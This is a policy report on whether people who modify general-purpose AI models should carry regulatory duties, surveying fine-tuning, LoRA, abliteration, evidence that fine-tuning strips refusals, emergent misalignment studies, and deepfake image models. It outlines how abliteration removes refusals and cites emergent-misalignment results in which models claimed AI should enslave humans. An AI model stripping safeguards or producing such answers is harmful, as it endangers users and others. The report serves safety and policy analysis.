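# Duties to Reduce Risk for Those Who Modify General-Purpose AI Models

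## Who modifies general-purpose AI models, and how

A general-purpose AI model, which some authors call a foundation model, can do many different tasks and be built into many products. Familiar examples are large language models such as OpenAI's GPT and Alibaba's Qwen. The organisation that trained such a model, its original developer, is often not the last to work on it. Banks, hospitals, software firms, university groups and hobbyists modify models that others trained, usually to make them better at one job or cheaper to run, and sometimes to stop them refusing requests. Governments have written most of their rules on these models with the original developer in mind. Whether those who make later changes should have duties of their own, such as registering or testing a modified model, is a neglected question according to *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung,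 2025). The paper defines a "downstream developer", or "modifier" in shorter form here, as anyone who changes a model that another party developed. The term doesn't cover people who use a model unchanged.

### From developer to user

In August 2026 Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, released Qwen3.8-27B. The "27B" stands for its roughly 27 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to an input. Qwen3.8-27B is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights. Alibaba released them through Hugging Face, a model host, which is a website that stores and distributes models. Within three months nearly 19,000 users had "liked" the model there, according to *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

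An account named DavidAU then posted a modified version with "Uncensored" in its name, the usual label for a model stripped of its trained refusals. In late October 2026, Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 1.73 million downloads for that version and 7.52 million for Alibaba's own. Some of those downloads were presumably by people who chat with the model on a home computer. Others may be for applications whose users never learn which model is answering them or who changed it.

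The chain described by Williams and colleagues also includes the firms that supply data and computing power, and the app stores that distribute finished products to the public. One company can have several of these roles. OpenAI, for example, trains GPT models, sells access to them and runs a store for customised versions. The weights of a closed model stay on the developer's servers, so modifiers work through an interface run by the developer or a cloud company.

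Several parties may also modify a model in turn. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, describes one IBM language model with 146 descendants. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that 7% of downloads went to models that had been through two or more rounds of derivation. The last modifier may know the original model only through an earlier modifier's notes.

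### Kinds of change

Hacker and Holweg (2025), in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, rank the ways of customising a model from shallow to deep. At the shallow end, the modifier writes a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before every user's message ("You are a tax assistant and discuss nothing else"). This doesn't change the model's weights, and deleting the prompt restores the original behaviour. Changing a setting such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is, is about as shallow.

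In retrieval, software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the model's input, so that the answer can draw on, for instance, a factory's maintenance manuals. The model's weights still do not change, but in one of Hacker and Holweg's scenarios the manuals are out of date and the assistant's answers put workers in danger.

Modifiers can also give a model tools and surrounding software, often called scaffolding. The software calls the model repeatedly, feeds its output back to it, and carries out the actions specified in that output, such as searching the web or running code. This lets a model that only produces text power an agent that works through a long task by itself. This method too can leave the weights unchanged, although modifiers sometimes train a model to use its tools better.

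Fine-tuning is the first modification in this section that changes the model's weights. The modifier collects examples, each a prompt with the answer it should get. A training algorithm measures how far the model's predictions are from those answers, adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the gap, and repeats. The dataset can be tiny compared with the original training data. Fine-tuning every weight of a large model still takes a lot of memory, so many modifiers use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. For example, a block of weights might be a matrix *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA freezes *W* and learns a correction *BA*, where *B* has 4,096 rows and *r* columns and *A* has *r* rows and 4,096 columns. The model then computes with *W* + *BA*. If *r* is 8, the correction has 65,536 numbers, 0.4% of the block. The modifier can merge the correction into the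 original weights or share it as a small separate file, called an adapter, which is useless without the base model. Either way, the model that runs has different weights from the one the developer released.

Reinforcement learning also changes the weights, but the model has no example answers to copy. It writes several answers to each prompt, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader may be a panel of people, another model, or an automatic check such as whether a program runs. Because nobody has to write the right answer in advance, the model can learn to produce better answers than its modifier could have supplied as examples.

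In continued pre-training, the modifier keeps training the model as the developer did, to predict the next word across a large body of raw text, but with new material, such as text in a language the developer neglected or from a scientific field. This is the usual way to add a large amount of knowledge. There is no sharp line between continued pre-training and fine-tuning, which differ mostly in how much data there is and whether anyone has arranged it into prompts and answers.

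Hacker and Holweg rank distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one's outputs, among the deepest modifications. It fits the ranking a little awkwardly because only the smaller model changes. The larger model's weights stay the same, and the person doing the distilling may never have had them. If the smaller model was someone else's open-weight release, that person has modified it but has only used the larger one.

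Several common changes are not on Hacker and Holweg's list. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model fits on a cheaper machine. Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one. "Abliteration" edits the weights directly, without any training. The modifier compares the model's internal activity on requests it refuses with its activity on requests it accepts, finds the pattern that separates the two, and removes that pattern from the weights.

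How much a modification changes a model's weights is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Quantisation alters nearly every weight but often changes the model's behaviour little. Scaffolding can turn a chatbot into a system that acts on its own without altering any weights. Williams and colleagues point out that prompts alone have overridden safety controls in models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

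### Downloaded weights and fine-tuning services

Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can change any of them, inspect the model's internal activity while it runs, and test it as often as their computing budget allows. The download does not include safeguards that the developer ran outside the model, such as a filter on its outputs. The developer does not see what the modifier does with the weights and cannot take them back. The modifier usually lacks much of the training data and the results of tests that the developer chose not to publish.

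When a modifier uses a developer's fine-tuning service, the developer keeps most of the control. The modifier uploads examples, chooses a few settings and pays. The developer trains the model on its own machines and gives the modifier a name to use when sending queries to the new version. The modifier never holds the weights and can learn about the result only by querying it. The developer can inspect the examples before training, test the modified model, filter its inputs and outputs, and close the account. These checks can fail, and the researchers who covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through such a service got past them.

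Oversight is probably harder when a modifier has the model's weights. But Williams and colleagues note that such a modifier may be better equipped to find and repair problems than one who works through an interface. This makes duties harder to draft, because the modifiers a developer can most easily monitor are also the least able to fix the faults they find.

Some services fall between the two. Tinker, a fine-tuning service from the American start-up Thinking Machines, offers only open-weight models (Hugging Face, 2026). The company that runs the training on such a service may see the modifier's data, but it did not necessarily build the model.

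### How many modifiers, and who

Nobody has a census of modifiers, so the usual substitute is a count of models on Hugging Face. Williams and colleagues cited 900,000 in early 2025, and the site listed 3,192,960 in late October 2026. That total includes both original and derived models. Counts of derived models alone are best documented for the Qwen family. Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives in March 2026. Its summer report, quoted by the analyst firm Constellation Research, gave 151,448, with 180 to 210 new ones appearing every day. According to 凤凰网, its autumn report gave more than 170,000.

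Alibaba claims a much higher total of more than 300,000, as Rai (2026) reported in August in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*. China's trade-promotion council, CCPIT, lists that total alongside the 151,448 "on Hugging Face alone", which suggests that much of the gap consists of models on other sites. The count also depends on the definition. In March, Hugging Face counted 113,000 derivatives, but over 200,000 when it included every model with a Qwen tag. Any estimate of how many filings a registration duty would produce therefore depends on what counts as a derivative, and could easily be off by a factor of two.

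Most of these models reach few people. The summer report found that 85.6% of models on the site had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and that 1.5% of models accounted for 99.2% of all downloads, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, published by the financial news site 华尔街见闻. A model with few downloads can still be dangerous, because a person who strips its safeguards in order to misuse it needs only one copy, so regulators can't judge risk by reach alone.

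Modifiers vary widely in size. The smallest are individuals and small groups, many of whom quantise and repackage other people's models. Unsloth, a community account that does this, is the third-largest source of derivatives on Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face, independent developers' share of downloads, including downloads of original models, rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025, while industry's share fell from around 70% to 37%. Mid-sized modifiers include university groups, start-ups and specialist firms. Williams and colleagues mention the medical model Meditron as an example.

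Modifiers also include some of the richest companies in the world. According to 华尔街见闻, most of the open models with more than 100 billion parameters that American organisations released in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tuned, quantised, converted or hardware-adapted versions of Chinese models, and the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD each posted over 200 new models of all sizes.

None of these counts includes the changes that customers make through closed services. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which permits modification, had more than 18,000 client organisations by late 2023, but that figure is old and includes clients who changed nothing. Low cost helps explain why modification is so common. Fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training, according to research that Williams and colleagues cite.

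### Roles under the EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act distinguishes a general-purpose AI model from an AI system, which is the product that someone builds around a model and gives a use. It also distinguishes the provider, who places a model or system on the market and bears the main duties, from the deployer, who uses a system under their own authority in a professional capacity. In the terms set out in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026), Alibaba would be the provider of a model, a firm that built the model into software for screening job applicants would be the provider of a system, and an employer who used that software would be a deployer. Writing a system prompt or scaffolding changes the system, while fine-tuning changes the model. Someone who fine-tunes a model may become the provider of a new one, though the Act itself does not make clear how large the change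 must be.

### How a change raises risk, and what the modifier knows

A modification can make a model more dangerous by making it more capable, by weakening its safeguards, or both. Training a model on a large collection of software flaws may make it better at breaking into computers. Removing a model's refusals adds no skills but lets users draw on those it already has.

If the original developer has tested what its model can do with refusals removed, the results give a rough upper limit on the harm that weakening the safeguards alone could cause. That limit doesn't apply when the modifier has added new capabilities, so someone has to test the modified model again.

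Modifiers also differ in what they know and want. Williams and colleagues distinguish intentional from unintentional increases in risk, and note that some modifiers are malicious. Dividing those who increase risk intentionally into two groups helps in designing duties.

An unaware modifier does not know that the risk has gone up. A bank might fine-tune a model on ordinary customer correspondence and never discover that the model now refuses fewer requests. An aware modifier knows that the risk has gone up but is modifying the model for another purpose, like a security company that teaches a model to find flaws so that its clients can fix them. A malicious modifier wants the harm or works for someone who does.

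The aware group is easy to overlook, but it is not small. Of the thirty models at the top of Hugging Face's trending list in late October 2026, four had "uncensored" or "abliterated" in their names, and one of those, an image generator, had 2.18 million downloads. The people who posted these models knew what they had removed, since they advertised it. Most of them probably had no particular harm in mind. They would learn little from a duty to test, whereas the bank might learn a good deal. The malicious modifier can ignore the duty and does not need to publish the model.

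## Evidence that modification raises risk

The best-documented danger in modifying a model is that it stops refusing harmful requests, whether or not the modifier intended this. Developers usually train a model to refuse late in development, and further training can undo the effect. Qi and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023 on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 Chat, both long since superseded. A policy brief on the findings from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024) reported that training on ten harmful examples led both models to answer most harmful prompts. Training on several popular datasets with nothing harmful in them also made the models answer significantly more such prompts.

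### Refusals lost by accident

Experiments on newer models have found the same effect with data that an ordinary business might use. *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* tested open chat models of up to 8 billion parameters before and after fine-tuning them on 5,000 pairs of real booking-support messages. On average, the models firmly refused 42.6% of harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench, a public collection, before the training and less than 10% afterwards. The refusal rate fell most when the messages still contained customers' personal details.

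Most of the work on specialist fields is about medicine. *SafeTune* (2026) describes a clinical assistant that researchers built by fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 patient-doctor consultations. After fine-tuning, the model's refusal rate on HarmBench, another collection of harmful prompts, fell from 87.0% to 57.5%, and it began answering questions about how to make illegal drugs. Its score on a test of medical knowledge fell only slightly, from 52.5% to 50.6%, so a modifier who checked only that score would not have noticed the problem.

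Two medical versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 also did worse than their originals on *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test built from Japanese conversations, on which a higher score is safer. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 4.50, compared with 5.60 for its original, and the 32-billion-parameter version scored 4.85, compared with 6.40. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) reports that a medically fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B did worse than the original on every safety-related measure in the study, and that the fine-tuning amplified demographic biases.

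General damage to the model doesn't seem to explain why fine-tuning weakens refusals. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), training the speech model Kimi-Audio on harmless questions and answers raised the share of harmful requests it complied with by 53 percentage points, while its score on a reasoning test fell by only 5. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) compared the changes that a real fine-tuning run made to a model's weights with random changes of the same size. The real changes raised the rate of unsafe answers in Korean by 14.1 points, and the random ones had no detectable effect. In another run, a small multilingual model trained to summarise news got better at summarising, but its rate of unsafe answers in Korean rose by 4.5 points. The exact sizes of these increases in Korean deserve some caution, because a second AI model decided which answers were unsafe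 and the paper's main question is how far to trust such judges.

Some fine-tunes do far less harm than others, even when they start from the same family of models and serve the same field. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, put 1,100 dangerous medical queries to 15 models, on subjects such as covert poisoning, overdose and drug interactions. GPT-5 judged whether each answer was unsafe and, separately, whether it contained concrete instructions that someone could act on. These are the results for two original models and some of their medical relatives:

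| Model | Unsafe answers | Actionable harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (original) | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-Medical-Finetuned | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| Llama3.1-Aloe-Beta-8B | 23.9% | 19.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical | 61.2% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (original) | 20.7% | 18.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Aloe-Beta-7B | 22.6% | 19.1% |

The jump from 1.6% to 61.2% needs a caveat, because Li and colleagues compared models that other people had released and did not run the training themselves. Some modifiers start from the raw version of a model, which its developer has not yet taught to refuse anything. A high rate of unsafe answers then means that the modifier never added safeguards, rather than that the modification destroyed them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which nobody had modified, also gave far more unsafe answers than one of the medical versions of Llama, so the choice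 of original model can matter more than the modification.

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found nearly the opposite result for UltraMedical, the worst model in the table. Safety improved consistently in UltraMedical but declined in Aloe, Meditron3 and OpenBioLLM, and medical fine-tuning had no significant overall benefit. The two groups may have tested different versions of UltraMedical, and they asked different questions, since this one was testing models that control a care robot.

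Safety tests often disagree about whether fine-tuning has made a model safer. *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, published in April 2026, covers 100 models, including widely used medical and legal fine-tunes. Harmless fine-tuning changed their measured safety considerably, but often improved a model's results on one test and worsened them on another. There is much less evidence on legal models than on medical ones, and almost all of it comes from this study.

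Chance also affects measured safety. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examines 150 fine-tuned versions of two models, produced using two datasets. Safety scores shifted, often substantially, when the researchers changed only the random seed, an arbitrary number that fixes details of training such as the order of the data. Scores also shifted with the temperature setting used in the tests. A change of 50 points is unlikely to be noise of this kind, but a change of three points from a single training run could be.

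### Emergent misalignment

Besides removing a model's refusals of harmful requests, fine-tuning can make it give harmful advice to people who didn't ask for any. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security hole and no warning about it. The model learned to write insecure code, as they expected. They then asked it questions unrelated to code, and 20% of its answers contained harmful content, such as claims that AI should enslave humans, praise for Nazi ideology or harmful advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. When they fine-tuned the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. They call this effect emergent misalignment.

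In control experiments by Betley and colleagues, training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in each example had asked for it, say for teaching. The insecure code alone therefore can't explain the effect, and they suggest that the model responds to the apparent intent behind the answers. An assistant that hides a security hole from a trusting user looks malicious, and training on thousands of such cases may make the model behave more maliciously in general.

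They also compared these models with models they had fine-tuned to stop refusing, which complied with harmful requests but did not show the same broad misalignment. The insecure-code models still refused most harmful requests. A modifier who tested only for refusals could therefore approve a model that gives ordinary users dangerous advice.

Researchers have since reported the effect with many kinds of training data. Bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports have all produced it, at rates of up to 40%. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. The model also became less honest on a separate test.

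Emergent misalignment is probably less universal than these results suggest. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open models from four families on insecure code, and trained a copy of each on secure code to subtract whatever harm any fine-tuning does. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of the open models showed it in both training runs: DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters. Three more showed it in one of two runs. Schreiber and Goldstein also point out that the original team picked the eight questions behind the 20% figure because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

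Researchers disagree about whether a modifier can avoid misalignment by stopping training early. Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment usually began after the model had learned most of its task. In five of the seven affected runs, they could stop at a point where the model had at least 90% of the skill and no detectable misalignment. Betley and colleagues had earlier studied Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and doubted that stopping early would work, because the model kept improving at its task after misalignment began. Both groups saw a stage at which the model had learned much of the task and was not yet misaligned, but they disagree about how much performance is lost by stopping there. A modifier would have to test for misalignment during training to know when to stop.

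A more basic objection is that the standard test may pick up something milder than malice. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for stronger evidence in this field, describes a model trained on data about aesthetic preferences that contained nothing harmful. Of the model's 918 coherent answers, 54 (5.88%) met the usual definition of emergent misalignment. Another team had reported 4.01% after training on insecure code. Without a harmless dataset for comparison, a rate of 5% is hard to interpret, though an effect this small can hardly explain rates of 20% or 40%.

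The effect may also be shallow. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports an experiment in which Qwen2.5-14B was trained on alternating rounds of harmful and good data. Misaligned answers rose sharply as soon as the harmful data arrived and fell back soon after the good data returned. The paper suggests that the change in the model's behaviour was brittle and superficial. That is encouraging for anyone who has to repair such a model, but bad advice is no less harmful to users when its cause is shallow.

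In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mostly normal recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. Even when 30% of the recipes were poisonous, the models gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but they gave some when a question touched on fish or the sea. A modifier with bad data on one topic could therefore end up with a model that passes a general test and fails only on that topic.

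It is unclear how often this happens to real modifiers. Most of the datasets in these experiments were written at least partly by other AI models, and several contain only bad advice, which few companies would knowingly train on. Betley and colleagues list the effect of natural data as an open question. One study they cite trained models on mistaken answers written by people and found broad misalignment, but those models also tended to become incoherent, which a modifier would be more likely to notice.

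### Gains in capability

A modification can also raise risk by making a model better at something dangerous. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues proposed compute-equivalent gain as a common scale for such improvements. Suppose a developer trained a model with *C* operations, and a modification then raises its score on some test to *s*. If an unmodified model of the same kind would need *C′* training operations to reach *s*, the gain is *C′*/*C*. A gain of 5 means the modification raised the score as much as using five times the training compute would have.

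According to Williams and colleagues' summary, most of the techniques that Davidson's team studied gave a gain of more than 5, and many gave more than 20. The techniques included teaching a model to use tools, better prompting, scaffolding, and generating several answers and choosing the best. The scale makes very different changes comparable, but each gain is measured on a particular test, so a modification that gives a gain of 20 on mathematics may not help on chemistry.

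The biggest change since then is training models to reason at length before they answer. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4o would have needed about ten times as much initial training to match o1, an early reasoning model, on three tests of science and mathematics. OpenAI did the reasoning training itself, with data and staff that few modifiers have, so the figure shows how much a model can improve after initial training but is little evidence of what an outsider could achieve.

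*PostTrainBench* (2026), a benchmark in which an AI agent does the modifying, provides better evidence for outsiders. The agent gets a raw model, one high-end chip and ten hours, and must find its own data and choose its own methods. The model it produces then takes one of seven tests, which cover mathematics, science, coding, health advice, general chat and the use of software tools. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) includes results for agents that run on the Chinese model GLM-5.2. One of these agents raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base from 4.5% to 30.0%, and that of SmolLM3-3B-Base, a small open model, from 4.6% to 23.0%. So a modifier no longer needs much expertise, or even much involvement, to change a model substantially.

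These gains are less alarming than they look, because a raw model scores badly on such tests partly because it has been trained little in following instructions. The developers' finished versions of the two models scored 44.8% and 46.6%, well above the agent's versions, so someone who wants a capable small model would do better to download the finished one. The agent did beat the developer on one narrow skill, tool use, where its version of Qwen scored 92% and Alibaba's scored 84%. This is roughly what one would expect of cheap fine-tuning. It can raise a single skill above the original developer's level without improving the model overall, and a single skill may be all that a malicious modifier wants.

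*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) found that less than $36 of computing improved an agent's performance on a set of hacking puzzles by more than 40%. At budgets this small, the main danger came from changes to how the agent ran, such as refining its prompt between attempts, which don't alter the model's weights. These changes depend on the agent being able to start over after each failure. That is possible in a puzzle but may not be on a defended company network, where a failed attack can alert the defenders.

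### What a lost refusal is worth

A lost refusal increases someone's ability to do harm only if the model knows the correct answer, the person has no other easy way of getting it, and the person can act on it. Refusal tests measure none of these conditions, so a fall in refusals doesn't show how much danger has risen. Li and colleagues also count actionable answers separately, which makes UltraMedical's 47.5% more informative than its 61.2%. However, another AI model judged the answers by reading them, and nobody checked whether the instructions would have worked.

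The clinical assistant whose refusal rate on HarmBench fell by 29.5 points adds almost nothing to what a person with bad intentions can already do. It has only 3 billion parameters, and its instructions for making illegal drugs are probably neither very good nor hard to find elsewhere. That person could instead download one of the popular "uncensored" models, which are larger and refuse less often.

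Safeguards matter more to people who weren't looking for a dangerous model. Someone in a crisis may ask their clinic's health chatbot about an overdose, and a refusal that points them to help could save their life. In Li and colleagues' test, deliberate overdose was among the weakest areas of Llama3.1-Aloe-Beta-8B. Accidental loss of safeguards therefore mainly endangers a product's own users, unlike deliberate removal, which mainly endangers everyone else.

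Williams and colleagues argue that the risk to everyone else also depends on how capable the original model is, but that a strong enough modification could make even a less advanced model dangerous. Before release, some developers test their open-weight models with the refusals removed, which at least shows what information the models can provide. Measuring added ability directly would require comparing how well people perform a harmful task, or a safe substitute for one, using the original model, the modified model or only a search engine. The fine-tuning experiments above score a model's answers and don't measure what a person can do with them.

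### Harm outside the laboratory

In March 2025 Williams and colleagues called verifiable examples of concrete harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce". They thought this was likely because it is hard to prove that a modification caused a given harm, and because journalists tend to report the misuse of an AI product without asking which model it used or whether anyone had modified that model. They thought it plausible that modified models had produced some of the pornographic deepfakes in the news, but they couldn't show it.

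*Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), by Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute, identified almost 35,000 image models that people had fine-tuned to depict a particular real person. The models were on Hugging Face and Civitai, a site for sharing image generators, with most on Civitai. They had been downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022. Women were the targets of 96% of them, including celebrities and women with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Many of the descriptions signalled that the models were meant for making sexual images without consent.

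This is the clearest case of real harm from modification because the change leads so directly to the victim. People make the modified model specifically to depict a woman whom the original can't reliably depict because she wasn't in its training data. Even here, the study counted only models and downloads, so it doesn't show how many images people made or what happened to the women in them. But it would be unreasonable to wait for that evidence before calling this harm.

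Misuse of text models is harder to trace. A phishing email or a piece of malicious code rarely shows which model produced it, let alone whether the model was modified, and the person responsible may have used several models. A short list of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence that modified text models do little damage, since the list would also be short if they did a lot of damage that nobody could trace.

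### How many modifications raise risk

Nobody seems to have measured what share of ordinary modifications makes a model materially more dangerous. The experiments mostly show what can happen when researchers choose the model, the data and the test. *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* comes closer to real practice with its 100 models, but some of these are the researchers' own controlled fine-tunes rather than popular releases, and different tests often gave conflicting results about which models had got worse.

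*Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) shows how hard it is to estimate what percentage of modified models are unsafe. The researchers collected 2,688 derivatives of popular small language models from Hugging Face, then kept those whose descriptions contained certain words about fine-tuning or safety. This filter suited their purpose, which was to test a repair method, but it means that the models they tested are not a random sample. We could therefore infer little about the rest from the proportion of unsafe models among them.

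The denominator is also a problem, because it includes modifications of models that had no safeguards to weaken. One model in the census is Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a raw model with no real training in refusal. In January 2026 the site had 234 fine-tuned versions of it, along with 10 adapters, 2 merges and 26 quantised copies. A count of "modifications that weaken safeguards" would treat all 272 as harmless, though some may be both useful and unsafe.

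Researchers could probably afford to make a decent estimate of how modification changes risk, at least for public models. A small fraction of the models on Hugging Face accounts for nearly all downloads, so researchers could draw a random sample weighted by downloads, run the same tests on each derivative and its original, and repeat the tests often enough to separate real changes from noise. The result would describe the models that most people use, but it would miss private fine-tunes on closed services and any copy that a malicious person modifies at home.

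## Placing duties on modifiers or on original developers

A government that wants fewer dangerous modifications can put duties on the people who make them, put duties on the companies that trained the original models, or add no new regulation and rely on guidance and the courts. Williams and colleagues compare these three options, which a government could also combine.

### Three options and an order of preference

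Duties on modifiers would let a regulator act directly against someone who has made a model more dangerous, and well-meaning modifiers would know what the law requires of them. But these duties would also extend rules that now concern a fairly small group of well-resourced companies to a huge and varied population, many of whom can't tell how their changes have affected the model.

Placing duties on original developers would keep the number of regulated parties small, and several developers already do some of the work, such as monitoring how customers fine-tune their models. But a regulator would have no direct authority over a modifier who bypassed the developer's controls. A developer could also avoid a ban on certain training data by having a subsidiary do the fine-tuning, unless the law applied the ban to whoever controlled both companies.

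Without new regulation, a government could publish voluntary guidance and clarify how tort law, which lets people sue over harm caused by carelessness, applies to modifiers. Guidance needs no legislation and lets a government test a requirement before making it compulsory. It may also help a small modifier press a large developer for information. But many modifiers have little time or money to follow advice that nobody enforces, and malicious ones will ignore it.

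Williams and colleagues list six types of duty that a government could place on modifiers. The examples here are possible rules, not existing law.

| Duty | What a modifier might have to do |
|---|---|
| Registration | Register with an authority before modifying any model above a set amount of training compute |
| Documentation | Update the original developer's documents to cover the change |
| Testing | Produce a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the modified model is safe enough for a stated use |
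| Safeguards | Add new safeguards, such as further safety training, if the change altered the old ones |
| Reporting | Record safety incidents and report them to the original developer |
| Internal policies | Adopt a written policy, for example on how to comply with copyright law |

An internal policy lowers risk only if it makes people more likely to do something else on the list, and a copyright policy has little to do with dangerous capabilities.

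Williams and colleagues would start with voluntary guidance for everyone. It would advise modifiers, for instance, to choose models with proper documentation and to assess the risk before release if they suspect a change has raised it. Next, when governments regulate original developers, they would require those developers to plan for likely modifications. Duties on modifiers would come last, and only if modified models still caused enough harm. A three-question test would determine which few modifiers were covered. Those modifiers would have to register and show either that the risk had not become unacceptable or that they had dealt with it.

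It makes sense to begin with measures that are cheap and easy to reverse. But a government that waits for confirmed cases of harm before taking the last step could allow a lot of damage, because harm from modified text models is so hard to trace. Registration and documentation might make tracing easier. The same article suggests that these light duties could show whether heavier ones are needed, which is a reason to introduce them earlier than its proposed order implies.

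### A yardstick for comparing duties

A duty to test prevents harm only if it reaches a risky modification, the test detects the risk, and someone then fixes the problem. If *N* is the number of risky modifications, the number prevented is

*N* × *r* × *d* × *f*

where *r* is the share that the duty reaches, *d* is the share of those in which the test detects the risk, and *f* is the share of detected problems that someone fixes. A modification can escape the duty because the rule doesn't cover it or because the modifier doesn't comply. Both lower *r*.

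In an example with invented numbers, modifiers make 10,000 changes in a year, of which 200 are risky, and they must test every one. If 60% comply, the tests detect 70% of the risky cases, and modifiers repair 80% of what they detect, the duty prevents 200 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 67 cases. That takes 6,000 tests, or about 89 for each case prevented. Although each of these rates is at least 60%, the duty fails to prevent about two-thirds of the risky cases.

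Compliance will vary among modifiers. Suppose 50 of the 200 risky modifications are malicious and only 5% of malicious modifiers comply. The duty would then prevent about 50 of the other 150 cases and between one and two of the malicious ones, for a total of about 52. If all 200 were malicious, it would prevent fewer than six and require nearly 5,900 tests. Even that estimate is generous, because it assumes that malicious modifiers who comply also repair 80% of the problems they find, when they may have wanted a dangerous model.

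Counting cases also treats all risky modifications as equally harmful. If each of the 50 malicious modifications does ten times as much harm as each of the others, the duty prevents 26% of the cases but only 10% of the harm. A duty may therefore be well worth having to prevent accidents, even if it does almost nothing to prevent deliberate misuse.

False alarms are another drawback. In the original example, modifiers test 5,880 harmless changes and 120 risky ones. A test that wrongly flags 5% of harmless changes would raise 294 false alarms, compared with 84 correct ones. Most modifiers who received a warning would be repairing a model that had nothing wrong with it, and they might stop taking warnings seriously.

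### The case for acting at the source

A common argument for regulating original developers, drawn from the economics of law, is that the duty should go to the "least-cost avoider", whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. The original developer is an obvious candidate because it has the staff and computing power, and because a safeguard built into its model passes to everyone who starts from that model, including people who would ignore a rule. If such a safeguard stopped a third of the 200 risky modifications in the example, it would prevent about 67 cases, the same number that 6,000 tests prevented, and modifiers would not have to do anything.

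Teichmann divides duties along the chain from developer to user by four principles: control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. The original developer controls the model's design and can foresee some general dangers, such as its use to write malicious software. Those who adapt a model know more about where it will be used. Teichmann therefore gives duties to both. This seems right, because who can best prevent harm depends on the modification.

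Original developers can't foresee every modification. Alibaba or Meta can know that fine-tuning often weakens refusals, but not that a particular travel company will train on booking messages that still contain customers' details. The travel company can check its own data and test the modified model. It may well be able to prevent that kind of accident more easily than the developer, provided it has a usable test and the developer has told it what to look for.

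Open weights weaken the argument in a different way, because the developer loses control once people have downloaded the model. Teichmann sees this loss of control as the reason the EU AI Act relaxes some duties for openly released models. But the developer had full control until it chose to release the weights, so it makes more sense to move its duties to before the release than to drop them. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) take roughly this view in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a framework from Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. Under the framework, developers who plan to publish the weights should act on signs of danger at a lower level of capability, because they will have few controls left after release.

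Developers may also forbid too much. A developer that could be fined for a customer's misuse but earns little from the customer's legitimate work has a strong incentive to refuse doubtful cases, such as a security firm that wants to train a model to find software flaws. Williams and colleagues also warn that duties to monitor could push developers into widespread surveillance, such as keeping customers' chat logs for long periods.

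A developer that decides who may modify its model, and how, gains power over potential competitors. It could reject a rival's project and call the decision a safety measure. Open weights limit this power, and Tse and colleagues count lower barriers to entry and stronger competition among the main benefits of open weights. Heavy duties on releasing weights could lead more developers to keep theirs closed. A regulator can reduce the problem by publishing the grounds on which developers may refuse a customer, but it then has to predict for itself which modifications would be risky.

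### Controls on customers and fine-tuning

The EU's regulation on explosives precursors requires companies that sell certain chemicals usable in bombs, such as ammonium nitrate, to verify that the buyer has a legitimate purpose, obtain documents such as a licence, and report suspicious transactions. Williams and colleagues suggest that model developers might similarly vet people who want to significantly modify their models.

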